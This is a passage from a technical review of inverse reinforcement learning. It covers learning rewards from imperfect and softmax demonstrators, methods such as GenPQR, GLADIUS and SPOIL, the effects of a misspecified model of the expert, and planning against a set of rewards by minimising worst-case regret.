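This holds because averaging the demonstrators' inequalities shows that the mixture falls at most ε short. No reward is larger than 1, so replacing d with d* changes the return by at most the sum of the differences between the two. For a single choice between two actions, the bound is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 if a demonstrator picks the right action 95% of the time and has a declared limit of 0.05.

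The second theorem doesn't need a good demonstrator. Call a reward bad if the optimal expert falls more than δ short under it. For every bad reward r̃, the theorem requires a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that fits the optimal expert, such that

- k's shortfall under r′ is within δ of its declared limit, and
- the optimal expert's lead over k is larger under r̃ than under r′.

Then no bad reward remains in the set. Under r̃, the optimal expert falls short of the best policy by more than δ, and expert k falls short of the optimal expert by more than ε_k − δ. Expert k therefore falls short of the best policy by more than ε_k, which violates its inequality.

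Kim and colleagues call this condition sufficient coverage, but it requires more than a demonstration of every right action. Suppose there are two equally likely situations, each with a right and a wrong action, and the true reward is 1/2 for each right action. Anna acts correctly only in the first situation and Ben only in the second. Each earns 1/4 when the best possible return is 1/2, so we declare each one's exact shortfall, 1/4. Now reverse the reward, giving 1/2 to each wrong action. Anna and Ben again earn 1/4 out of a possible 1/2, so the reversed reward satisfies both constraints. But the optimal expert earns nothing under the reversed reward, so the theorem's condition fails because Anna and Ben both do better than the expert.

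### Choosing by comparison with a baseline

The 2026 paper selects a reward from the set much as the 2024 paper did, by maximising the average demonstrator's lead over a baseline policy that is known to be worse:

maximise Σ r(s, a) (d̄(s, a) − d_base(s, a)),

where d̄ is the average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures. In the example, take a baseline that is wrong in both situations. It beats Anna and Ben under the reversed reward, so the selection rule avoids that reward. The rule puts all the reward on the two right actions, and the constraints then force an equal split, because any other split would push Anna or Ben over the limit. This recovers the true reward exactly.

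However, the rule's usefulness depends heavily on the baseline. Kim and colleagues suggest a uniformly random policy when nothing better is available. In this example, that policy's occupancy measure equals the average of Anna's and Ben's, so the lead is zero under every reward and the rule gives no guidance.

The paper offers two further ways to narrow the set of rewards. One requires a minimum slack on state-action pairs that no demonstrator visits, which makes policies that visit those pairs look worse. The other uses known differences in performance, such as Anna beating a third demonstrator by at least 0.1.

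Kim and colleagues compare their method with maximum entropy IRL, which fits one reward to all the demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrators are softmax experts. They prove that maximum entropy IRL can fail where their method succeeds, using an example with one nearly optimal demonstrator and many bad ones. Each bad demonstrator's shortfall has a declared limit of 1. No shortfall can exceed 1 anyway, so the bad demonstrators' inequalities rule out no rewards. Maximum entropy IRL, however, includes every bad demonstrator in its likelihood, and enough of them outweigh the good one.

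The first experiment uses a 20 × 20 grid in which the agent starts anywhere and has to reach one corner. Twenty portals offer shortcuts. In one version, demonstrator k knows the first k portals, so later demonstrators do better and the twentieth is optimal. In the other version, each demonstrator knows only one portal. Demonstrators ignore the portals they don't know about and walk instead. Each contributes 100 trajectories of 40 steps and has a declared limit of 0.1. The table gives the optimal policy's mean shortfall under the learned reward, over 20 random maps.

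| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more portals than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more portals than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Strikingly, demonstrators who each know only one portal together lead to a reward whose optimal policy loses little, even though none of them is close to optimal. Maximum entropy IRL hardly improves, because 19 of the 20 demonstrators walk past any given portal.

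These numbers describe only the reward that the baseline rule selected, whereas the theorems bound every reward left in the set, so the experiment tests the constraints and the selection rule together. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages maximum entropy IRL because it had no baseline to learn from. Its temperature was also fixed at 1 while the rewards had to sum to 1 over 2,000 state-action pairs, which limits the probability the model can assign to any choice.

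### Neural rewards and values

For problems too large for a linear programme, Kim and colleagues represent r and v with neural networks and turn the constraints into penalties. Write [x]₊ for x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- the baseline's return minus the average demonstrator's return, under r;
- λ₁ times the average over demonstrators of [(1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s) − Σ d_k(s, a) r(s, a) − ε_k]₊²;
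- λ₂ times the average over recorded state-action pairs of [r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] − v(s)]₊².

The first term is the selection rule, the second penalises demonstrators who exceed their limits, and the third penalises violations of the Bellman inequalities. The method computes all the averages from recorded data, so it needs no simulator.

In the linear programme, v is an upper bound on every policy's return because the Bellman inequalities hold everywhere. Replacing the inequalities with penalties removes this guarantee. It would be harmless if each inequality failed by at most 0.01, since the bound would then be wrong by at most 0.01. But the penalty controls only the average squared violation, and an average of 0.0001 could mean a violation of 0.01 at every pair or a violation of 1 at one pair in 10,000. In the second case, a policy that keeps returning to that pair could earn far more than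 v allows.

The penalty also does not constrain rewards for actions missing from the data, so the networks can give those actions any reward. Random transitions cause another difficulty, because in a large problem each state-action pair may appear only once, leaving a single observed next state to estimate the average of v(s′). Squaring the positive part then penalises the noise in that estimate, even where the inequality holds on average.

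Training may not find the best networks either. The problem is convex with linear features, so a solver can find the optimum, but it isn't convex with neural networks. Kim and colleagues leave convergence outside the scope of their paper.

They tested a version of this method on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each of 2,000 training tasks asked an arithmetic question that takes one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing or raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. The win rate was how often the trained model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name, on 200 new tasks. Over 10 runs it averaged 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 0.323, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

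The baseline in this test is the same answer with "unknown" in place of every tool. It contains exactly the demonstrators' mistakes, so subtracting it cancels their errors and leaves only the correct calls. Maximum entropy IRL was applied to the demonstrations without this correction. The test therefore shows how useful a well-chosen baseline can be, but little about how much the constraints contribute. Even with all five tools demonstrated, the model preferred the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

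The language model also learned advantages directly, with a variant of the loss that has no separate reward or value network. This is enough to rank answers to a given question. It doesn't produce a reward that someone could use in a new environment, so the version with two networks remains untested.

Finally, the user has to choose the limits ε_k. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring the penalties and the performance on held-out data. The penalties alone are a poor guide, because constant rewards satisfy the constraints however strict the limits are, even when the true reward does not. The demonstrators' lead over the baseline is a better warning sign, because it shrinks towards zero if only uninformative rewards are left.

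## Softmax experts: reducing the problem to classification and regression

A softmax expert sometimes takes worse actions, but less often the worse they are. The frequencies of its choices therefore measure the differences in value between actions, whereas an exactly optimal expert shows only which actions are best. For example, if a driver takes the motorway on 80% of mornings and the back road on the rest, we can work out how much better the motorway is.

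A softmax expert takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ).

The number τ > 0 is the temperature. At a low temperature the expert almost always takes the best action, and at a high one the choices are nearly random. With an infinite horizon and discount factor γ, the Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a], where V(s) = τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ).

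This V is a smoothed version of the maximum over actions. Machine learning researchers usually justify the smoothing with the entropy bonus introduced earlier, hence the name maximum entropy IRL. Econometricians derive the same equations from a different model, called dynamic discrete choice, in which the expert always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a random shock that the observer can't see. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) sets out the equivalence, so methods from either field apply to both.

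### The rewards that fit

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives τ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting this into the equation for Q gives

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a].

Any bounded function V yields a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. If we define r from V by the formula and set Q = τ log π + V, then τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ) equals V(s) because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so all the equations hold. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) proves that every compatible reward has this form.

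In the explicit formula for an optimal expert, both V and the penalties on the untaken actions were arbitrary. Here only V is arbitrary, because the action probabilities determine the penalties. From now on, let τ = 1, so that rewards are in units of the temperature. In the road example, the motorway's reward must then exceed the back road's by exactly log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The rewards that fit therefore form a line, instead of the half square that fit an optimal expert.

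The remaining freedom in V often doesn't matter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that if the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, all the compatible rewards agree on the difference in value between any two policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) therefore recommends log π itself, which is the reward with V = 0, for comparing policies. The compatible rewards also agree about the effect of a toll. If a toll lowers the motorway's reward by 0.5, its lead falls to 0.89 and the driver takes it on 71% of mornings. (The toll has to be in units of the temperature, which choices alone don't reveal.)

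V does matter if the transitions change. Suppose a commuter takes the motorway to the ring road 80% of the time and the back road to the town centre otherwise, with no further choices and no discounting. Roadworks then divert the back road to the ring road. If V is the same at the ring road and the centre, the commuter should still take the motorway 80% of the time. If the ring road is worth 1 more than the centre, the figure falls to 60%, and if the centre is worth 1 more, it rises to 92%. The rewards in all three cases fit the original journeys perfectly.

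### Picking one reward

To single out one reward, the user has to add a condition, called a normalisation. The most common names an anchor action whose reward is known in every state, such as a reward of zero for doing nothing. More generally, the user can choose a reference policy μ and require its average reward in each state to equal a given function g:

Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

An anchor action is the case where μ always takes that action. Substituting the formula for r turns the condition into a linear equation for V,

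V(s) = g(s) − Σ_a μ(a | s) log π(a | s) + γ E_μ[V(s′) | s],

which has exactly one bounded solution when γ is below 1. This is the ordinary recursion for the value of policy μ, with an unusual reward.

The normalisation comes from the user's knowledge and can't be confirmed from the recordings. In the commuter example, setting the reward for arriving anywhere to zero makes V zero in both places, which gives a prediction of 80%. That prediction is wrong if the commuter likes the town centre.

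### Why the earlier lower bound does not apply

The lower bound for exactly optimal experts relied on the fact that a single unexpected action in one of S states could rule out every reward except zero. Softmax methods avoid this problem by making two assumptions that are incompatible with the lower bound.

Softmax methods assume that a limited class of functions can represent the expert's policy, at least approximately. In the one-feature example from the lower bound, a softmax expert with a linear reward takes a₁ with the same probability in every state. Such an expert cannot deviate in just one state, so a learner can estimate that probability from any sample of states. Softmax methods also average the error over the states and actions that the expert visits, so a state that turns up once in a million steps hardly affects it.

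Neither assumption is enough on its own. If the class were not limited, the expert could do anything in the states missing from the recordings, which might be most of them. Averaging is also needed because even a limited class might contain two policies that differ sharply in one rare state.

### Classify the actions, then run regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* turns the linear equation for V into a method called GenPQR (generalized policy-to-Q-to-reward). The method needs only recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state.

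1. The learner trains a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state. The logarithm of its predicted probability is û(s, a), an estimate of log π(a | s).
2. It solves Q(s, a) = û(s, a) − g(s) + γ E[Σ_a′ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)] by repeated regression. Starting from Q = 0, it computes the right-hand side for each recorded transition, fits a function of (s, a) to the results, and uses that function as the next Q.
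3. It sets r̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

The classifier in the first step sorts states by the action the expert is likely to take. This is unrelated to reward classification, which accepts or rejects whole rewards.

Suppose the driver faces the same choice every morning with discount factor γ = 0.9, and the back road is an anchor with zero reward. The log-probabilities are −0.22 for the motorway and −1.61 for the back road. Always taking the back road has value −1.61/(1 − 0.9) = −16.1, which is also Q for the back road. Q for the motorway is −0.22 − 0.9 × 16.1 = −14.7. Subtracting the anchor's value from each Q gives rewards of 1.39 for the motorway and 0 for the back road, as expected.

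Treating IRL as supervised learning is an older idea. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists two early papers by Klein, Geist, Piot and Pietquin: *Inverse reinforcement learning through structured classification* (2012) and *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (2013). GenPQR's direct predecessor, DeepPQR, requires a fixed anchor action and estimates that action's value using only the transitions where the expert took it. GenPQR's regressions use all the transitions.

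### How accurate the reward is

GenPQR's guarantee bounds the root-mean-square error of the reward over the states and actions in the expert's data. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the error from stopping the regressions early, it is at most of order

(√C/(1 − γ)) · (ε_F + √(d_F/n) + √(d_U/(pn))).

Here n is the number of transitions, and d_F and d_U measure the sizes of the function classes used for the regressions and the classifier, respectively. The term ε_F is the largest error the regression class makes in representing one step of the recursion. Every action has probability at least p, and C measures how well the data cover the reference policy. The number of states does not appear in the formula.

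Rare actions can increase the amount of data the bound requires. If the anchor is the expert's rarest action, with probability p, C can grow as 1/p², so the last term can grow as p^(−3/2). Reducing the anchor's probability from 10% to 1% then multiplies the required number of transitions by 1,000. The user can avoid part of this increase by choosing a reference policy close to the expert's, but must then know the expert's average reward in each state.

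Coverage depends on which states the reference policy visits. In a classic econometrics problem that John Rust introduced in 1987, a manager decides each period whether to replace a bus's engine. Upkeep costs more as the mileage rises, and replacement resets the mileage. If "keep the engine" is the anchor, the second step of GenPQR has to work out the value of never replacing it, a policy that reaches mileages the manager almost never allows. If "replace the engine" is the anchor, the reference policy keeps returning to the lowest mileage, where there are plenty of data.

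The published theorem doesn't cover the second choice either, because it also requires the reference policy's long-run states to include every state the expert visits, and a bus whose engine is replaced every period never gets past the lowest mileage. This requirement is unnecessary, since expanding the recursion step by step gives a bound of the same form provided only that the data cover every state and action the reference policy reaches from the expert's states.

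### Experiments with GenPQR

The experiments use a simulated problem with five continuous state variables, five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, and the results are averages over 100 runs. With 200 recordings of 10 steps each and an anchor action that the expert took 16% of the time, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 2,500 recordings and an anchor taken 25% of the time, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. When there were 40 actions, the expert used the anchor only about 800 times, and DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

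In these tests both methods obtained the expert's policy from adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy against each other. Using a plain classifier instead reduced GenPQR's error from 0.63 to 0.37 with 1,000 recordings. A neural version of maximum entropy IRL had an error of 1.17, and using the estimated log π as the reward gave an error of 3.40. Log π would rank policies correctly in the original environment if the estimate were exact, so much of that last error may come from the normalisation.

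Another test replaced the anchor with a second dataset that recorded states and noisy rewards but not actions. A hospital, for example, might know how its patients fared but not which treatment each received. The average reward in each state provides g, with the expert's own policy as μ. With 20 actions and 5,000 extra records, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor. With only 100 extra records, the two methods had about the same error.

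The neural version ran only eight rounds of regression. At γ = 0.9, this can leave up to 43% of the initial error in Q, although errors that are the same for every action cancel in the reward. More importantly, the simulated expert was a softmax expert with a known temperature and an anchor whose reward was zero, so the experiments test the estimation but not the model of behaviour.

### Fitting the policy and the values together

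Kang and colleagues combine the two steps in a method called GLADIUS. It trains one network for Q by minimising the sum of two losses. The first is the usual classification loss, −log π_Q(a | s), where π_Q is the softmax policy for Q. It determines the differences in Q between actions. The second applies only when the expert took the anchor action, and it is the squared error in the recursion,

(r(s, a) + γ E[V_Q(s′)] − Q(s, a))²,

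where V_Q is the smoothed maximum of Q. It determines V, because the anchor's reward is known.

As in the neural method for imperfect demonstrators, having only one recorded next state per transition adds noise to the squared error. If γ = 0.95 and the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, the squared error averages 22.6 even when Q is correct. GLADIUS corrects this by training a second network, ζ(s, a), to predict V_Q(s′) and subtracting γ²(V_Q(s′) − ζ(s, a))² from the loss. The reward is then Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a), so the learner never has to estimate the transition probabilities.

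With N transitions and T training steps, the root-mean-square error in Q is of order N^(−1/2) + T^(−1/4) in the best case the theorem covers, so halving the training error takes 16 times as many steps. The guarantee requires that the class contain the true Q and that small changes to the network's weights can move its outputs at all the recorded states independently. The second condition can hold only if the network has at least as many weights as it has outputs across those states.

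On the bus problem, with 1,000 buses observed for 100 periods each, GLADIUS estimated the rewards with an average error of 0.52%. Rust's original method had an error of 0.71%, although it was given the true transition probabilities and the correct formula for the costs. Adding 100 irrelevant state variables raised GLADIUS's error to 11%. That is impressive for such a large state space, but the theorem doesn't explain it. The training data contained about 80,000 states, nearly all different, and the network's two hidden layers of ten units gave it far fewer weights than the theorem requires.

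The low average error also reflects the concentration of data at low mileages. In one set of results, 99.6% of the decisions to keep an engine came at mileages 1 to 5, on a scale that runs to 20. At mileage 10, which never appeared, GLADIUS estimated a reward of −9.36, while the true reward was −10.

### The smallest reward in the family

Instead of using anchors, Belomestny and colleagues choose the compatible reward with the smallest mean square over the expert's states and actions. For the driver, this gives rewards of 0.28 for the motorway and −1.11 for the back road, which differ by 1.39 and average zero over the driver's choices.

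Finding the smallest reward is an orthogonal projection, which can't enlarge an error, so the reward is about as accurate as the estimate of log π. This removes the factor 1/(1 − γ) that appears in GenPQR's bound. But the projection depends on the environment and on the expert's behaviour in it, so the same true preferences can produce different smallest rewards in different environments. The smallest reward is a conventional choice of one member to represent the family, and nothing suggests that it would predict the commuter's response to roadworks better than another member.

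If a class of fixed size contains the expert's policy, the root-mean-square error falls as N^(−1/2). If we know only that the Q-function is smooth, with about β derivatives in d state variables, the error falls as N^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithms. With β = 2, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data for one state variable, 128 times for 10 and 4,096 times for 20. A lower bound of the same order shows that no learner can do better using smoothness alone, even if it is given V. So for softmax experts too, large state spaces are manageable only if the policy has structure the learner can use.

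The exact projection requires known transitions. When they are unknown, the paper approximates them with a limited set of basis functions and computes the projection from the expert's trajectory. The factor 1/(1 − γ) then reappears, multiplied by the approximation error.

| Method | Reward it estimates | Error when everything is well specified | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPQR | The one fixed by μ and g | n^(−1/2) for classes of fixed size | Every action has probability at least p; the data cover μ |
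| GLADIUS | The one fixed by an anchor action | N^(−1/2) + T^(−1/4) at best | The class contains the true Q; the network is very wide |
| Least squares | The smallest compatible reward | N^(−1/2) for classes of fixed size, N^(−β/(2β+d)) for smooth Q | The expert keeps revisiting all parts of its state distribution; no action is too rare |

All three methods take the temperature and discount factor as given.

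### What imitation needs

Weaker assumptions are enough if the goal is only to match the expert's performance. In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) assume nothing about how the expert chooses, so the expert may be inconsistent or react to the whole history. They instead assume that under the unknown true reward, every policy's Q-function is linear in d known features, as it is in a linear MDP.

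The SPOIL algorithm uses the fact that the expert's return minus that of a policy π equals the average of Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) over the expert's states and actions. Q^π is unknown but linear, so SPOIL looks for a policy against which no linear Q-function gives the expert's actions a large advantage. In each round, it finds the linear Q-function that most favours the expert's actions over those of its current policy, then shifts the policy towards actions with high values under that function. After many rounds, it returns one of its policies at random.

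With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, on the order of d/((1 − γ)²ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the policy's expected return within ε of the expert's. For general function classes, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Neither number depends on the complexity of the expert's policy.

In a linear MDP with 500 states, 1,000 actions and 7 features, SPOIL did well at imitating both a simple expert and a neural network trained to behave like it. Behaviour cloning, which fits a classifier to the expert's actions, did much worse on the neural network, even though its policy class contained that expert. Moulin and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would probably do better than SPOIL if the policy were simpler than the environment.

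SPOIL doesn't return a reward. Each Q-function it uses is the one least favourable to the current policy, and it needn't resemble the true Q-function. Kang and colleagues similarly say that the first term of their own loss is enough for imitation, but that recovering the reward needs both terms. Their imitation results are mixed, although they report that behaviour cloning consistently beat GLADIUS. In a simulated moon landing, behaviour cloning reached 106% of the expert's return from seven recordings, against 101% for GLADIUS, but from one recording GLADIUS led by 107% to 103%.

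### When the expert is deterministic

As with the muffin-eater, no bounded reward fits a deterministic expert exactly, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In practice a classifier returns small positive probabilities, and the user sets a minimum for them. GenPQR's experiments use 0.01. With two actions, this would make the log-probability of the expert's action log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 higher than that of the other. With a minimum of 0.001, the difference would be 6.9.

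The direction of the preference is still right. If the classifier identifies the expert's action in every state, that action has the highest value of û there, and adding the V terms doesn't change which policy is best, so the deterministic expert is optimal under the learned reward. But the user's minimum determines the size of the preference. A driver who values the motorway at 1 and the back road at 0.99, and always takes the motorway, would appear to dislike the back road strongly. For an optimal expert, this method can return one member of the feasible set, but it doesn't show how wide that set is.

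### When the expert makes other kinds of mistakes

Other departures from the model are harder to notice. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability fits the softmax model perfectly for some reward, so a good fit is not evidence that the model is right. For example, a driver who rarely takes the back road because they don't know it is open can make exactly the same choices as one who dislikes it. The demonstrators in the portal experiment made the same kind of mistake as the first driver.

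A learner can also infer the wrong reward by assuming the wrong kind of softmax expert. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the expert described above from a Boltzmann-rational one, who also chooses by a softmax but values each action as if all later choices would be optimal. Suppose two roads have the same immediate reward. The first leads to a junction with two equally good exits, and the second leads to a place with only one exit, which is just as good. The expert described above adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the first road's value for the extra exit, and so takes that road two-thirds of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly concludes that the first road's immediate reward is higher by 0.69.

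Skalse and Abate study which errors in the model of the expert leave the conclusions intact. For the Boltzmann model, only an error in the temperature preserves the ranking of all policies. If the data come from exactly optimal or maximum-entropy experts instead, the learner can even get the optimal policies wrong.

In later work on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the softmax, is robust to small changes in the expert's policy. Under the reward (0.01, 0) the driver takes the motorway 50.25% of the time, and under (0, 0.01) 49.75%. Telling these opposite preferences apart with 95% confidence takes about 100,000 mornings. This is consistent with the guarantees for GenPQR, which concern root-mean-square error, because that error is only 0.01 between the two rewards. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the scale of rewards, so it counts the two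 as completely different. Their measure matters to someone who wants a reward to optimise, because an optimiser acts on small preferences as firmly as on large ones.

A slightly wrong discount factor can also cause a large error. If the true value is 0.95 and the learner assumes 0.90, then for the same V the reward formula is off by 0.05 · E[V(s′)]. When two actions lead to states whose values differ by 100, this shifts their relative reward by 5, far more than the 1.39 that separates the driver's two roads. Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small mistake in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can cause a large error. Their proofs rely on rewards with very large V terms. An anchor action limits the size of V, and therefore the error, but only if the anchor's reward is correct.

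People deviate from the softmax model in known ways. They tend to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and they are often sensitive to risk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review attempts to build such biases into IRL. One experimental study they cite found that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

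Learning the expert's biases from the same recordings as the reward does not remove the need for a model. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that degenerate explanations remain possible, even for a learner that prefers the simplest explanation overall. For instance, an expert who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative.

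## Choosing and planning with an approximate set of rewards

People usually learn rewards to decide how a robot or program should act, but the accepted rewards may favour different actions. The regret of a policy under a reward r is the best possible return under r minus the policy's return under r. Since nobody knows which accepted reward is true, a cautious user wants a policy with small regret under all of them.

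In the expert's own environment, the user can already achieve this by copying the expert, without learning any rewards. The expert's regret under r is the non-compatibility score of Lazzati and colleagues, so it is at most Δ under every reward that passes the threshold Δ.

Departing from the expert's behaviour can easily increase regret. In the muffin-eater example with Δ = 0.1, one accepted reward gives 0.9 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup. If the user serves cake instead of the muffin one day in ten, the user's regret under this reward rises from 0.1 to 0.29. No policy in this example has a smaller worst-case regret than copying the expert.

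Copying the expert also has bounded regret when the environment changes slightly. Suppose that for every state, action and stage, the absolute changes in the next-state probabilities add up to at most η. Then the return of any policy changes by at most ηH(H − 1)/2, and so does the best possible return. Copying the expert therefore has a regret of at most Δ + ηH(H − 1) in the new environment, however many states there are. With H = 10 and η = 0.001, the change adds at most 0.09 to the regret bound.

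So a set of rewards is mainly useful when the environment changes a lot or when the expert's usual actions are no longer available. It can also help without these changes if there are several imperfect demonstrators, because their combined constraints can favour a policy that none of them follows, as with Anna and Ben.

### When the muffin runs out

Suppose the kitchen has run out of muffins. The cake reward and the swapped reward both score 0.01, but cake is worth 2 more than soup under the cake reward and 2 less under the swapped reward. Always serving cake therefore has a regret of zero under the cake reward and 2 under the swapped reward. Tossing a coin to choose between them has a regret of 1 under both rewards, and no policy has a smaller worst-case regret.

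A user with no demonstrations could toss the same coin and get the same guarantee. A stricter threshold would not help, because the rewards (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1) both fit the muffin-eater's behaviour exactly.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for a given task. For planning, this loss is the regret. If an exactly optimal agent eats the muffin, the uninformativeness is 0 for the full menu and 1 for the menu without the muffin.

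This measure is less strict than asking whether all the accepted rewards lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate note that a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough for planning, but rewards with different optimal policies can also be harmless. Suppose the only remaining candidates for the rewards of three actions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.99, 1, 0). They have different optimal actions, yet always taking the first action has a regret of at most 0.01. Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly recommend an even mixture of the first two actions in this case, which has a regret of 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the first action about 99% of the time.

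### Worst-case return or worst-case regret

Another cautious rule is to choose the policy with the highest worst-case return. This rule can't rank policies over the whole accepted set. A constant reward of −1 is compatible with any behaviour and gives every policy a return of −H, the lowest possible, so all policies have the same worst case.

The rule is also sensitive to constants added to other rewards, so removing the constant rewards is not enough. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses worst-case return and illustrates it with two routes. The top route earns 100 under one candidate reward and 70 under another, while the bottom route earns 90 under both, so the bottom route has the better worst case. Adding a constant to the second reward that raises both routes' returns by 100 changes no preferences, but it gives the top route the better worst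 case, 100 against 90. The regrets stay the same, at most 20 for the top route and 10 for the bottom one.

Measuring each policy's lead over a fixed reference policy would cancel the constants, but then the zero reward causes trouble. Under the zero reward every lead is zero, so no policy can guarantee a positive one, and the reference policy itself already guarantees zero. (Kim and colleagues also subtract a baseline, but they look for the reward that most favours the demonstrators, not for the worst case.)

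Regret depends on the scale of the rewards instead. If we divide the second of Huang and colleagues' original rewards by 10, the top route's largest regret falls from 20 to 2, and that route becomes the better choice. In a set that contains every scaled-down copy of its members, the largest copies determine the worst case, so the limits on the rewards determine how much each preference counts. The user has to set some limit, because without one every policy can have infinite worst-case regret, as in an example from Lazzati and Metelli's paper on reward centroids.

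### The cost of minimising regret

Worst-case return is easier to compute. If the accepted set is convex, the highest worst-case return equals the smallest value of J*(r) over the set, with J* computed in the new environment. J* is convex, so any local minimum over the set is also a global minimum.

To find a policy's worst-case regret, the user must instead maximise J*(r) − J^π(r) over the set. This function is convex too, so it can have local maxima at many corners of the set. Xu and Mannor proved in *Parametric Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2009) that finding the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in all cases.

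*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) solves the problem exactly for finite state spaces by alternating between two steps. The first finds the best policy against a short list of rewards. The second searches the whole set for the reward that gives this policy the most regret and adds it to the list. The method stops when no reward in the set gives the policy more regret than those already on the list.

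Suppose the list for the menu without the muffin starts with only the cake reward. The best policy serves cake, and the search returns a reward under which serving cake has a regret of 2. Once that reward is added to the list, the best policy tosses a coin to decide what to serve. The search then finds no regret above 1, so the method stops.

Regan and Boutilier found that few rounds were needed but that each could take a lot of computation. The search for the worst reward is an integer programme with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. For 30 yes-or-no state variables and two actions, that is about 2.1 billion variables. They also tried letting the programme's variables take fractional values, which is much faster, but the search may then miss the worst reward, so the reported regret can be too low.

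They also use the regret calculation to decide what to ask people. Each question has the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", and they choose questions whose answers could reduce the worst-case regret. They found good policies while much of the reward function was still imprecise. For the muffin-eater, a few questions about cake and soup could be enough to decide what to serve, while further questions about the muffin would be useless.

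Comparing two given policies is much easier than finding the best one. The difference between their returns is linear in the reward, so finding the largest and smallest differences over a convex set of accepted rewards is a convex problem. Rob-ReL, the algorithm in Lazzati and Metelli's robustness paper, finds both values and reports their midpoint, which is off by at most half the distance between them.

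Rob-ReL was tested on a simulated road with 12 states and five stages, using six pieces of feedback from a simulated person called Alice. The feedback was consistent with one policy leading the other by anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated the lead at 0.2, with a possible error of 0.82, and the true lead was 0.39. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the feedback wasn't enough to determine which policy Alice preferred. The test used exact policies and transitions. When Rob-ReL has to estimate the transitions, its guarantee requires a number of episodes that grows with the square of the number of states, so it isn't suited to large state spaces.

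### Searching the set by cuts

Even a linear problem over the accepted set looks difficult at first, because the set's definition contains one inequality for every policy that might beat the expert. Convexity lets the user discover these inequalities as they become relevant. Huang and colleagues do this for rewards that are linear in known features:

1. The learner proposes a reward r.
2. It plans the best policy π for r in the expert's environment.
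3. If π beats the expert by at most Δ under r, it accepts r.
4. Otherwise it adds the inequality J^π(r′) − J^E(r′) ≤ Δ and proposes a reward r′ that satisfies all the inequalities so far.

No policy beats the expert by more than Δ under an accepted reward, so every accepted reward satisfies the new inequality, but the rejected reward r violates it. One planning call therefore cuts away r and many other unacceptable rewards without removing any accepted ones. For example, if the learner proposes the soup reward to explain the muffin-eater, the planner returns the policy of eating soup, and the cut removes every reward that values soup at more than Δ above the muffin. A similar cut for cake completes the description of the accepted set.

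With linear rewards, each cut consists of dH numbers, which are the differences between the two policies' average features. The number of cuts depends on the number of weights rather than the number of states. Suppose there are 100 weights, H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, and the user wants to maximise a linear quantity over the accepted set to within 1% of its range. If the learner always proposes the centre of gravity of the remaining region, each cut removes at least 37% of the region's volume. About 2,200 planning calls are then enough, compared with 20¹⁰⁰ for the earlier grid search. Calculating the centre of gravity takes a lot of computation, so practical methods approximate it and need more planning calls.

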